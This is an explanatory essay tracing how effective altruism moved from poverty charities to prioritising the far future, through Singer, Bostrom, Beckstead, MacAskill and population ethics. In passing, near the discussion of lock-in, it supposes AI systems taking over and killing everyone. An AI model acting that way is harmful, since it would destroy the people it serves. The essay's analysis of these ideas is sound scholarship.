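# How effective altruism came to prioritise the far future and AI risk: from astronomical waste to longtermism

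## What was effective altruism, and what did it mean to choose a cause?

Effective altruism is a project and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It took shape between about 2007 and 2011 in Oxford and the United States, among philosophers, students and a few people from finance. Its early organisations mostly looked for charities that helped very poor people at low cost. Within about a decade, many of its leading figures had come to think they could do the most good by protecting the far future, above all from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

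An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, though authors word the definition differently. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential or global catastrophe. The argument that inspired the movement's Oxford founders was about refugees in Bengal and included neither idea.

### The pond and the first organisations

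Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while poverty, a cyclone and a civil war were driving at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitution. He assumed only that it is bad for people to suffer and die from lack of food, shelter or medical care. He then argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He thought he needed only a weaker version of this principle, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. In his example, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy.

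The principle applies wherever the child is. Singer concluded that a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as a neighbour's child ten yards away. He allowed one practical exception, which matters later on, that we may know better what a nearby person needs and be better able to provide it. He thought that by 1971 fast transport and relief workers on the spot had mostly removed that excuse. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that as far as he knew nobody had disputed the claim about distance as such, though he offered no survey of the literature.

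According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the charity evaluator began with eight friends in the finance industry who were trying in their spare time to decide where to donate. They found little public information on whether charities' work succeeded, and private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and left their jobs to do the research full time. Karnofsky later co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that began inside GiveWell. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

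Effective altruism in Oxford began in 2009, when Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, promised to give a large part of his income to effective charities. He and William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher, then set up Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. It launched in November 2009 with 23 members (Giving What We Can, 2019). Within a year, according to its own history, 64 people had joined and their pledges came to $21 million.

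MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to apply the same thinking to careers. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life. According to *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the group was first called High Impact Careers and strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Todd, who has led the organisation for much of its history, had taken the Giving What We Can pledge after a talk by Ord, according to 80,000 Hours.

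The two Oxford groups wanted a common legal body, which became the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) dates the name to a vote among seventeen people on 3 December 2011. They included Ord, MacAskill, Todd and Nick Beckstead, who was then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University and later wrote his dissertation on the importance of the far future.

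Outsiders associated effective altruism with fighting poverty. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based society reaches $250m in charity pledges* described Giving What We Can as a society aimed at ending global poverty. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (lukeprog, 2013) listed the movement's causes roughly by size and visibility, with poverty reduction first. Even in 2019, MacAskill complained that journalists and academic critics wrote almost entirely about the movement's work on poverty.

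The movement dropped one part of Singer's argument, his claim that giving to famine relief is a duty and that it is wrong not to give. MacAskill's definition contains no duties and describes two projects, working out how to do the most good with given resources and acting on the findings. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no demand for sacrifice in the definition. Giving What We Can had also found from experience that people took the pledge more readily when the organisation presented giving as an opportunity.

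### Choosing the cause before the charity

A cause area is a broad problem, such as global health or AI risk, that someone chooses before picking a particular charity or career. Most donors never make this choice deliberately. For example, someone whose relative died of cancer may give to cancer research, and a careful donor may compare cancer charities. Effective altruists first ask whether cancer is the problem where their money would do the most good.

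The order matters if causes differ a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best charity in one cause produces 10 units of benefit per £1,000 and a middling charity in another produces 50. A donor who finds the best charity in the first cause still does only a fifth as much good per pound as a donor who picks the middling charity in the second.

MacAskill uses "cause-neutrality" to mean being open in principle to working on any problem, and choosing only by how much good the work would do. He thinks this follows directly from assuming that the aim is to do as much good as possible and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. It does, but only for someone who has adopted that aim. In the interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk raised the worry that a person who gives to her home town out of love for the place has made no mistake about bed nets, because she was never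 trying to benefit the world at large. MacAskill accepted that not all giving has to follow effective altruism, but answered that helping strangers should still be part of what motivates people who are rich by world standards.

Giving What We Can's own pledge was not cause-neutral at first. In the 2011 wording, reproduced in *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), members promised a tenth of their income to the organisations best able to "fight poverty in developing countries", so they could choose the charity but not the cause. In *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* (October 2014), Hutchinson proposed on the organisation's behalf to open the pledge to anything that would "improve the lives of others". She argued that a member might well start out thinking poverty was the best target and later decide it was factory farming, and that it would be odd if changing her mind meant leaving.

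One member replied that practically every morally serious person agrees that it is good to give to the desperately poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have far less support from common-sense morality. He feared that insiders would keep poverty as a façade while privately thinking something else mattered more. He argued that neutrality makes an organisation somewhat less trusted by the public and less clear about its purpose, though he did not deny that another cause might do more good. The staff went ahead, and the new wording was in place by early January 2015.

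Comparing causes as different as malaria and biological terrorism requires a common measure that can handle uncertainty. Effective altruists generally use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a health programme might be certain to save 10 lives, while a political campaign at the same price has a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The programme's expected value is 10 lives and the campaign's is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives, so the campaign is five times better on this measure, even though it has a 99 per cent chance of failing.

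If the campaign's chance of success is only 0.1 per cent, its expected value drops to 5 lives, fewer than the programme saves. The comparison therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured and perhaps nobody can. MacAskill acknowledges that effective altruism does not rely only on randomised trials, and he gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question no trial could settle. This is reasonable, since a question can still need an answer when it is hard to study. But the further people apply expected value beyond what trials can test, the more they rely on judgement. Someone can also prefer to save 10 lives for certain, even when the campaign has the higher expected value, without making an error in arithmetic. She has chosen not to let expected value decide, and many philosophers find that position appealing when the probabilities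 are minute and the potential benefits enormous.

### From distant people to future people

Singer argues that distance does not matter morally, and it is natural to ask whether the same is true of time. If a company buries a leaking drum of poison, and a child drinks from the well above it a hundred years later, the delay hardly seems to excuse the company.

MacAskill states impartiality as a precise condition. Two possible worlds are equally good if they contain exactly the same people, finite in number, and the same pattern of wellbeing, even if the levels are swapped among those people. If Ana has a wellbeing of 80 and Ben has 40, for example, swapping their levels makes the world neither better nor worse. The condition doesn't depend on when people live, so Ben counts for as much as Ana even if he lives in the year 2200, as long as he exists in both worlds.

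Economists usually do treat dates as relevant, by discounting future benefits. At a yearly discount rate *r*, they divide a benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away for less than a two-millionth. Some of the reasons for discounting are compatible with impartiality. Money invested today grows. Later generations may be richer, so an extra pound would help them less. The world may also end before the benefit arrives, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of that has almost exactly the same effect on the calculation as a 1 per cent discount rate, although people might be able to reduce that chance.

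Pure time preference discounts wellbeing itself, simply because it comes later. At a rate of 3 per cent, a population that stayed the same size and equally happy for ever would be worth only about 34 years of its present wellbeing, which would leave no argument for prioritising the far future. Someone who agrees with Singer that distance is morally irrelevant will find it awkward to deny the same of time, since a date alone looks just as arbitrary. A defender of discounting can say that we owe more to our contemporaries and grandchildren than to remote descendants, as we owe more to our own families than to strangers. That is a respectable view, but it appeals to relationships rather than dates, and it also counts to some extent against Singer's conclusion about Bengal.

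The harder step concerns people who may never exist. MacAskill's definition of impartiality only covers comparisons between worlds with the same people in them, so it doesn't apply to the choice between human survival and extinction, which greatly affects who exists. That comparison requires another principle, and the two most important candidates give very different answers.

Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing and hold that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum. Adding a person with a wellbeing of 50 raises the sum by 50, as does lifting an existing person from 20 to 70. On this view, a happy life that is never lived is a loss. If humanity could have lasted for millions of years, extinction would therefore destroy far more value by preventing future lives than by killing the people alive at the time.

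On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Creating happy people is therefore not in itself a gain, because if they never exist, there is nobody for whom that is worse. Extinction would still be a catastrophe on this view, because it would kill everyone now alive, but the millions of years without people afterwards would not make it worse.

Each position has an uncomfortable consequence. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 have a total wellbeing of 800 billion, while a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1, have a total of 1,000 billion. Total utilitarians have to call the second world better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and his 1984 statement of it appears on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. Person-affecting views run into trouble because large policies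 change who meets whom, and so which children exist. Suppose a government squanders its country's resources, and two centuries later the inhabitants have poor but still worthwhile lives. These particular people would never have existed under a thriftier policy, so the waste made none of them worse off, and a simple person-affecting view gives no ground for complaint on their behalf. Philosophers have proposed many intermediate positions, but none has won general agreement.

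People did not have to take a side to become effective altruists. MacAskill says explicitly that his definition admits different views of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with these cases. He also notes a slip in the Centre for Effective Altruism's more popular definition, which speaks of benefiting others. Read literally, that wording excludes anyone who thinks that creating good lives does good without benefiting the people created. In a 2017 survey of the movement, 52.8 per cent of respondents said they leaned towards utilitarianism. But they had chosen to take part, and the answer options MacAskill lists do not separate total utilitarians from other kinds.

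People with both outlooks took the pledge. Before it was changed in late 2014, members already promised to help people "now and in the years to come". Hutchinson reported that some of them thought the best way to help was to make the far future go well, while others thought that only current people matter. *GWWC Pledge History* points out that, under the earlier wording, a member could give to reduce existential risk only if this still seemed the best use of the money when counting only the benefit to people in developing countries.

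Even a person who accepts the total view and refuses to discount the future can hesitate to prioritise it, because Singer's practical exception applies more strongly to distant generations. Relief workers in Bengal could see whether the food arrived, but a donor who hopes to improve life in the year 2500 will never learn whether she did. She may care about future people exactly as much as present ones and still give to malaria prevention because its results can be checked.

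A reader could accept Singer's pond argument and still reject any of the several further steps that led to prioritising the far future. Nick Bostrom was the first philosopher to argue in detail for taking all of them. Born in Sweden and trained in physics, logic and philosophy, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

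## Why did Bostrom put reducing existential risk above every other goal?

Parfit had already made the central comparison in 1984, at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to consider three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more.

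Parfit thought the step from 99 per cent of people dying to everyone dying was much bigger than the step from peace to 99 per cent dying. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 1 per cent of people survive, their descendants may rebuild and go on for most of that time, but if nobody survives, that whole future is lost. He expected utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness, and others because science, the arts and moral progress would end when they had barely begun. Someone with a person-affecting view can still answer that the second step is worse only because 80 million more people die.

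Parfit ranked outcomes but left open how much anyone should do to prevent the worst of them. Bostrom estimated the size of the loss and multiplied it by probabilities, which turned the ranking into a claim about what people should work on.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with the loss caused by delay. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with worthwhile lives, and each year before it does so, the chance to support some of those lives is lost.

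To estimate the loss from delay, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He took from an unpublished manuscript an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second. A typical estimate for a human brain is about 10^17 operations per second or fewer. Computers powered by all the stars could then perform 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55 operations per second, enough to run 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated minds at once. If each lives for about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

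This estimate assumes that a simulated brain would be a person with experiences like ours. For readers who doubt that, Bostrom offered a second estimate using only biological humans. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives per second. He also mentioned a much higher figure, 10^46 lives per century, but thought it unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use.

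The argument also rests on the ethical assumptions that future lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that future welfare doesn't count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thought he could relax the last two assumptions and allow some discounting, but this works only if the discount rate is extremely low or falls over time. The supercluster is roughly a hundred million light years across, so settlers would need tens of millions of years to spread through it. Discounting at a constant 3 per cent a year divides the value of a benefit 10,000 years away by about 10^128, and 10^38 lives cannot make up for that.

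### Why safety came before speed

Bostrom rejected the conclusion that people should focus on settling the supercluster sooner, because humanity might never settle it at all. He raised that conclusion himself because it seemed to follow from his argument so far. Settling the supercluster a single second sooner would add 10^29 lives, which no ordinary charity could match.

Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value *v* each year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *d* × *v*, while reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by *p* gains *p* × *T* × *v* in expected value. The two are equal when *d* = *p* × *T*. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

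The yearly value *v* has dropped out of the equation, so the choice between speed and safety does not depend on whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or 10^23, or on whether humanity ever leaves Earth, as long as the future is long. The enormous populations matter only for comparing either goal with ordinary charity.

Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He also claimed that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on the date, which is a little too strong. In the calculation above, settling space a year earlier matters as much as raising the probability of settlement by one in a billion, so a project that saved a year and added a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction would be worthwhile. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody can control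 risk that finely. A much more important problem is the assumption that humanity will last a billion years once it avoids the present danger. If a danger returned every century, the expected future would be far shorter.

The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by comparing proportions. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it probably runs down by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. A decade of delay therefore loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. If the entry is right that most existential risk comes from new technologies, speeding up technology in general may do harm, because the added risk could easily outweigh the tiny gain from earlier progress.

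Later writers changed the meaning of "astronomical waste". Bostrom used it for the value lost while the resources of space go unused, and he argued that this loss should not drive decisions. Many effective altruists now use it for the value lost if humanity dies out and never uses those resources. The entry *Astronomical waste* cites Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste to expect if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal, who applied the phrase to extinction in 2019. The entry suggests calling the newer meaning "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015. A reader who knows only the newer meaning could easily miss that the cost in the subtitle of Bostrom's paper is the cost of delay.

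### What about people who are alive now?

Bostrom gave a different answer to person-affecting utilitarians, who do not count the lives that extinction would prevent. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, or 240 billion years from the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom thought this loss was roughly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should take existential risk very seriously, but that where she ought to work depends on where she can do the most good.

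Bostrom then argued that some people now alive might live to see that future, if medicine learned to stop ageing or technology advanced very fast. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 per cent, because technology forecasts have such a poor record. But that record is also a reason to distrust forecasts of such breakthroughs, and it gives no particular support to 1 per cent over 0.01 per cent. If we accept his figure, a small chance of living for billions of subjective years can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The person-affecting utilitarian then wants humanity to survive and the new technology to arrive before she dies, so she has to weigh speed against safety.

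In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through this trade-off for AI far more capable than humans. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds their yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

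This doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. A person taking that risk would give up 40 years of life for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400. The expected value is 42 years, but almost anyone would refuse. Bostrom himself notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. His later models therefore give extra years less and less weight as a life gets longer. They also allow safety research to reduce the risk over time, so the choice is about when to launch.

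In those models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly. But if progress is very slow, launching early can be better, because waiting would achieve little. For many settings, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, since researchers would learn fastest with the real system to test.

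About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If these people would otherwise have shared in the benefits, and the chance of catastrophe is fairly small, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about sixteen months, compared with ten million years for the total utilitarian in Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*.

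In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He adds in a headnote to the forum version that this work might never get done. In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, apparently written by Bostrom himself, he says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. So he has not withdrawn his earlier ranking, though his new results show how heavily it depends on counting people who may never exist.

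### Maxipok and the calculation of 2013

Bostrom's practical rule, which he called maxipok, was that people who want to benefit humanity impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He stated it in *Existential Risks* (2002), a year before *Astronomical Waste*, and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

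The name plays on maximin, an older rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom thought maximin was useless here. No choice removes every chance of extinction, so every option has the same worst result, and a strict follower of maximin should act as if extinction were coming anyway. Bostrom joked that this meant we should all start partying. Maxipok takes into account how likely catastrophe is, so it can favour an option that makes it less likely. Bostrom described maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since people have other moral aims too.

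The 2013 paper also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, the number of future lives is 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^16. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, therefore saves an expected 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, which is a hundred million.

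Suppose this reduction cost £1 billion, an invented figure. That would be £10 per expected life, far less than any health charity needs to save a life. But this calculation doesn't show whether spending £1 billion would achieve the reduction, do nothing or make matters slightly worse. A donor would need separate evidence about biological weapons, AI or whatever risk she hopes to reduce.

Bostrom's more ambitious version starts from an estimate of 10^52 possible lives, most of them simulated and spread through space. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. Reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20) would therefore be worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom's printed answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. Readers who repeated the calculation found that his figure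 was too low by a factor of ten billion.

Correcting the mistake only helps Bostrom's case, but it is worrying that an error of that size can make no difference to the conclusion. With numbers like these, no realistic fact about malaria nets could change the result, however well established, while a guess about a probability of 10^−20 can determine it. Decision theorists use the term fanaticism for letting tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh near-certain, ordinary goods. Someone who thinks that people can noticeably reduce existential risk doesn't need such tiny probabilities, and can put Bostrom's argument in a much less fanatical form.

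### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Under maxipok, every OK outcome is equally worth aiming for. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that our most important decisions matter most for their effects on the far future, but deny that reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve that future.

In their main example, terrorists could soon make weapons capable of killing everyone, and there is a 1 per cent risk that they cause human extinction within the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable forever. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the government, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the world government has a value of 95. Under maxipok, the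 government is still the better choice, because it makes an OK outcome more likely.

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Compared with a baseline *b*, the gain from an action *x* is

(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

The first term is the gain from lowering the risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. Relative to the status quo, the world government scores 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. Maxipok works well when the second term is always small.

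Bostrom had recognised this condition in 2013, in a reply to Beckstead's argument that people could also improve the far future by changing its course in other lasting ways. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a precise assumption they call Dichotomy, under which almost all the probability lies either near zero value or near some very high value, and nothing we do can move the future anywhere in between.

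Bostrom expected something like this because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi respond by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they change his mind. His society could end up almost anywhere between terrible and excellent. The example is extreme, but it shows that long life and great power don't guarantee good values.

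One could instead defend maxipok by claiming that value has an upper limit, so that any decent future comes close to the maximum. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people does seem close to the best possible. But extreme suffering seems to get worse without limit as more beings suffer. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and by the paper's calculation, even a chance of about one in 10^22 of filling them with misery could then make human survival bad in expectation, so this defence might end up recommending extinction.

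Another possibility is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they think it would not support Dichotomy even if true, because different groups might each control part of space. If groups that pursue the best use hold 60 per cent of space and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future has about 60 per cent of its possible value. Giving the first groups one more percentage point of space would then add as much value as removing a one-percentage-point risk of extinction from a future that would otherwise reach its full value.

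Such differences matter only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think at least some probably could, because AGI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend distant star systems against almost any attacker. They consider lasting lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but offer no calculation. Even if only the end of civilisation had permanent effects, maxipok would need changing. A civilisation run by AI systems that had killed everyone would still originate from humans, so preventing the takeover would lose its special importance.

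Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version for general readers, prompted some good objections on the EA Forum. One commenter pointed out that a rule of thumb isn't true or false, so we should judge maxipok by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules people might actually follow. A single invented case is weak evidence of that. MacAskill and Assadi also tested a stricter rule than the one Bostrom proposed, and didn't show that people who abandoned maxipok would choose better.

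The same commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that people could predictably lock in might leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Those changes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent most of the bad outcomes that concern MacAskill and Assadi. This is the best defence of the rule, because it allows for exceptions such as a divided universe while keeping maxipok as a guide in most cases. However, it depends on an unproven guess about how much value a typical lock-in would destroy.

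Another commenter defended maxipok because it is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever. This advantage holds when the catastrophe is extinction, but it mostly disappears if maxipok also has to cover every lock-in that wastes nine-tenths of the future, since governments would first have to agree on what a good future contains.

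## What did Beckstead's dissertation add to the argument?

Bostrom's strongest conclusion applied only to total utilitarians. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) tried to reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that people with other moral views could accept. He wrote the dissertation while working in the new movement. Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013). By July 2013 he was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. According to PhilPeople, a short version, *A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, came out in 2019 in an Oxford University Press collection on effective altruism.

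The argument has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Humanity could do some things that we should expect to alter the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can alter it by that much, then what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for its long-run course.
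5. So that is what matters most.

For the third step, it is enough to make the future one millionth better. By "humanity" Beckstead means our own species and any valuable successors we might have. He asks only which consequences are best for the world, so he leaves open how much anyone has a duty to sacrifice. He says he doesn't have great confidence in his thesis, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

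### Four assumptions about the value of history

Beckstead estimates the value of history by dividing it into long periods, such as centuries, scoring how well each one goes, and adding up the scores. He offers this as an approximation for realistic cases, and it depends on four assumptions.

Period Independence means that a good century adds the same amount to history whatever happens in other centuries. In the dissertation's example, world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast population in an unreachable region of space-time, whose members had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the universe has already contained so much good that the system is now much less important. This seems absurd, and Period Independence explains why, since those earlier lives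 don't affect how much good future centuries on Earth would add.

Some philosophers think that a life that gets better over time is worth more than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total wellbeing, and the same could be said of history. Beckstead answers that such concerns mostly favour a long future, because humanity's greatest achievements probably lie ahead. That is an optimistic guess, and someone who expects a long decline could use the same concern to argue against him.

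Additionality means that a century in which people live good lives in a well-organised society is better than a century in which nothing of value happens. People with strict person-affecting views reject this, even though it sounds hard to deny.

Temporal Impartiality means that the value of a century doesn't depend on its date, which rules out pure time preference. If someone buries broken glass in a forest, it is just as bad for a child to step on it 110 years later as 10 years later. Some economists object that without discounting we would have to spend far too much on future generations. Beckstead answers that we can limit how much people have to sacrifice without pretending that the later injury is less bad.

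Risk Neutrality means that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Beckstead needs this assumption because any single project will almost certainly not affect humanity's survival, so its value for the far future lies in the small chance that it will.

These four assumptions don't imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarians, for example, can accept all four. They subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding it up. If that amount is 10, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 have a total of 700 billion, while a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 have a total of minus 9,000 billion. On this view, the smaller, happier population is better.

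In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill describe Beckstead's assumptions as "somewhat broader" than Bostrom's total utilitarianism, which seems right. Beckstead hardly specifies what makes a century good, so an egalitarian or someone who values art for its own sake can use his method. But adding up centuries is a lot like adding up lives and produces the same kind of enormous total.

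### Ten billion expected years

The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that our descendants last that long below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, and he uses 1 per cent to be cautious. If they do last that long, he gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of settling other star systems and surviving for 100 trillion years, which is how long some stars will burn. The expected length of the future is therefore at least

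0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years,

or 100 million centuries.

Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction adds about a millionth to this figure, or 10,000 years, which is 100 centuries. If people instead made so much progress on the world's present problems that this century went twice as well, they would add the value of one century. Reducing the risk is therefore a hundred times better, if future centuries are on average as good as ours. Beckstead thinks humanity could manage such a reduction, because it has already tracked most large asteroids, cut its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance, and could do all of this better. He doesn't estimate what this reduction would cost.

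Nearly all of the 10 billion years come from the chance of settling space. If our descendants never leave Earth, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years gives only 10 million expected years, and the same reduction in risk adds 10 years. Doubling the value of this century would then be ten times better. The result also depends on the two guesses of 1 per cent. If each were 0.1 per cent, the reduction in risk would be worth as much as doubling the value of the century. Beckstead defends his figures by arguing that lower ones would require more certainty about the future than anybody has. This is reasonable for a single guess but less convincing when the result depends on multiplying two.

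The comparison leaves out what Beckstead calls ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the parents have more free time, the child may grow up to be a more productive worker, and other people benefit in turn. Many such small benefits could speed up economic and technological development. To show how much that might matter, Beckstead supposes a 1 per cent chance of war between nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1 per cent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. Getting through the same stage of development in 99 years instead of 100 lowers the chance of war by a hundredth. The risk of extinction then falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−8, which adds 100 expected years, as much as doubling the value of this century. He accepts that someone else might calculate that faster development shortens the future by a similar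 amount.

Beckstead also drew a conclusion from ripple effects that is hard to reconcile with effective altruism's early work on poverty. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. For a similar reason, he came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important compared with other goals.

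Other things are seldom equal, since it usually costs far more to save a life in a rich country. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the dissertation. Beckstead says nobody knows how much ordinary good deeds affect the distant future, or how positive those effects are. Higher productivity mostly makes development faster, and he argues that the speed of development matters less in itself than its direction.

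### Why not simply minimise existential risk?

Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness, science and so on over time. A trajectory change is a lasting change in these graphs. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so, so he mostly sped up progress. The framers of the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and later generations have found theirs hard to alter, so they probably changed the country's trajectory.

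Preventing extinction is the most extreme trajectory change, but a small one can also be very valuable. If an improvement in moral values made the whole future one millionth better, it would be worth as much as removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Losing that improvement would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the loss would not be drastic. Beckstead therefore thinks that Bostrom's maxipok rule does not follow from the size of the future. Preventing a catastrophe would be better than making a small positive change, but the small change might be much easier. Beckstead had made reducing existential risk the top global priority in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, which seems to be an earlier outline of the dissertation, but his final advice was to focus on trajectory changes in general.

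This advice is more defensible than Bostrom's but harder to follow. Beckstead says that reducing existential risk may be the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it helps even if we know very little about that future. Other changes are harder to plan. For example, nobody could have predicted how the life of Jesus would affect the world two thousand years later.

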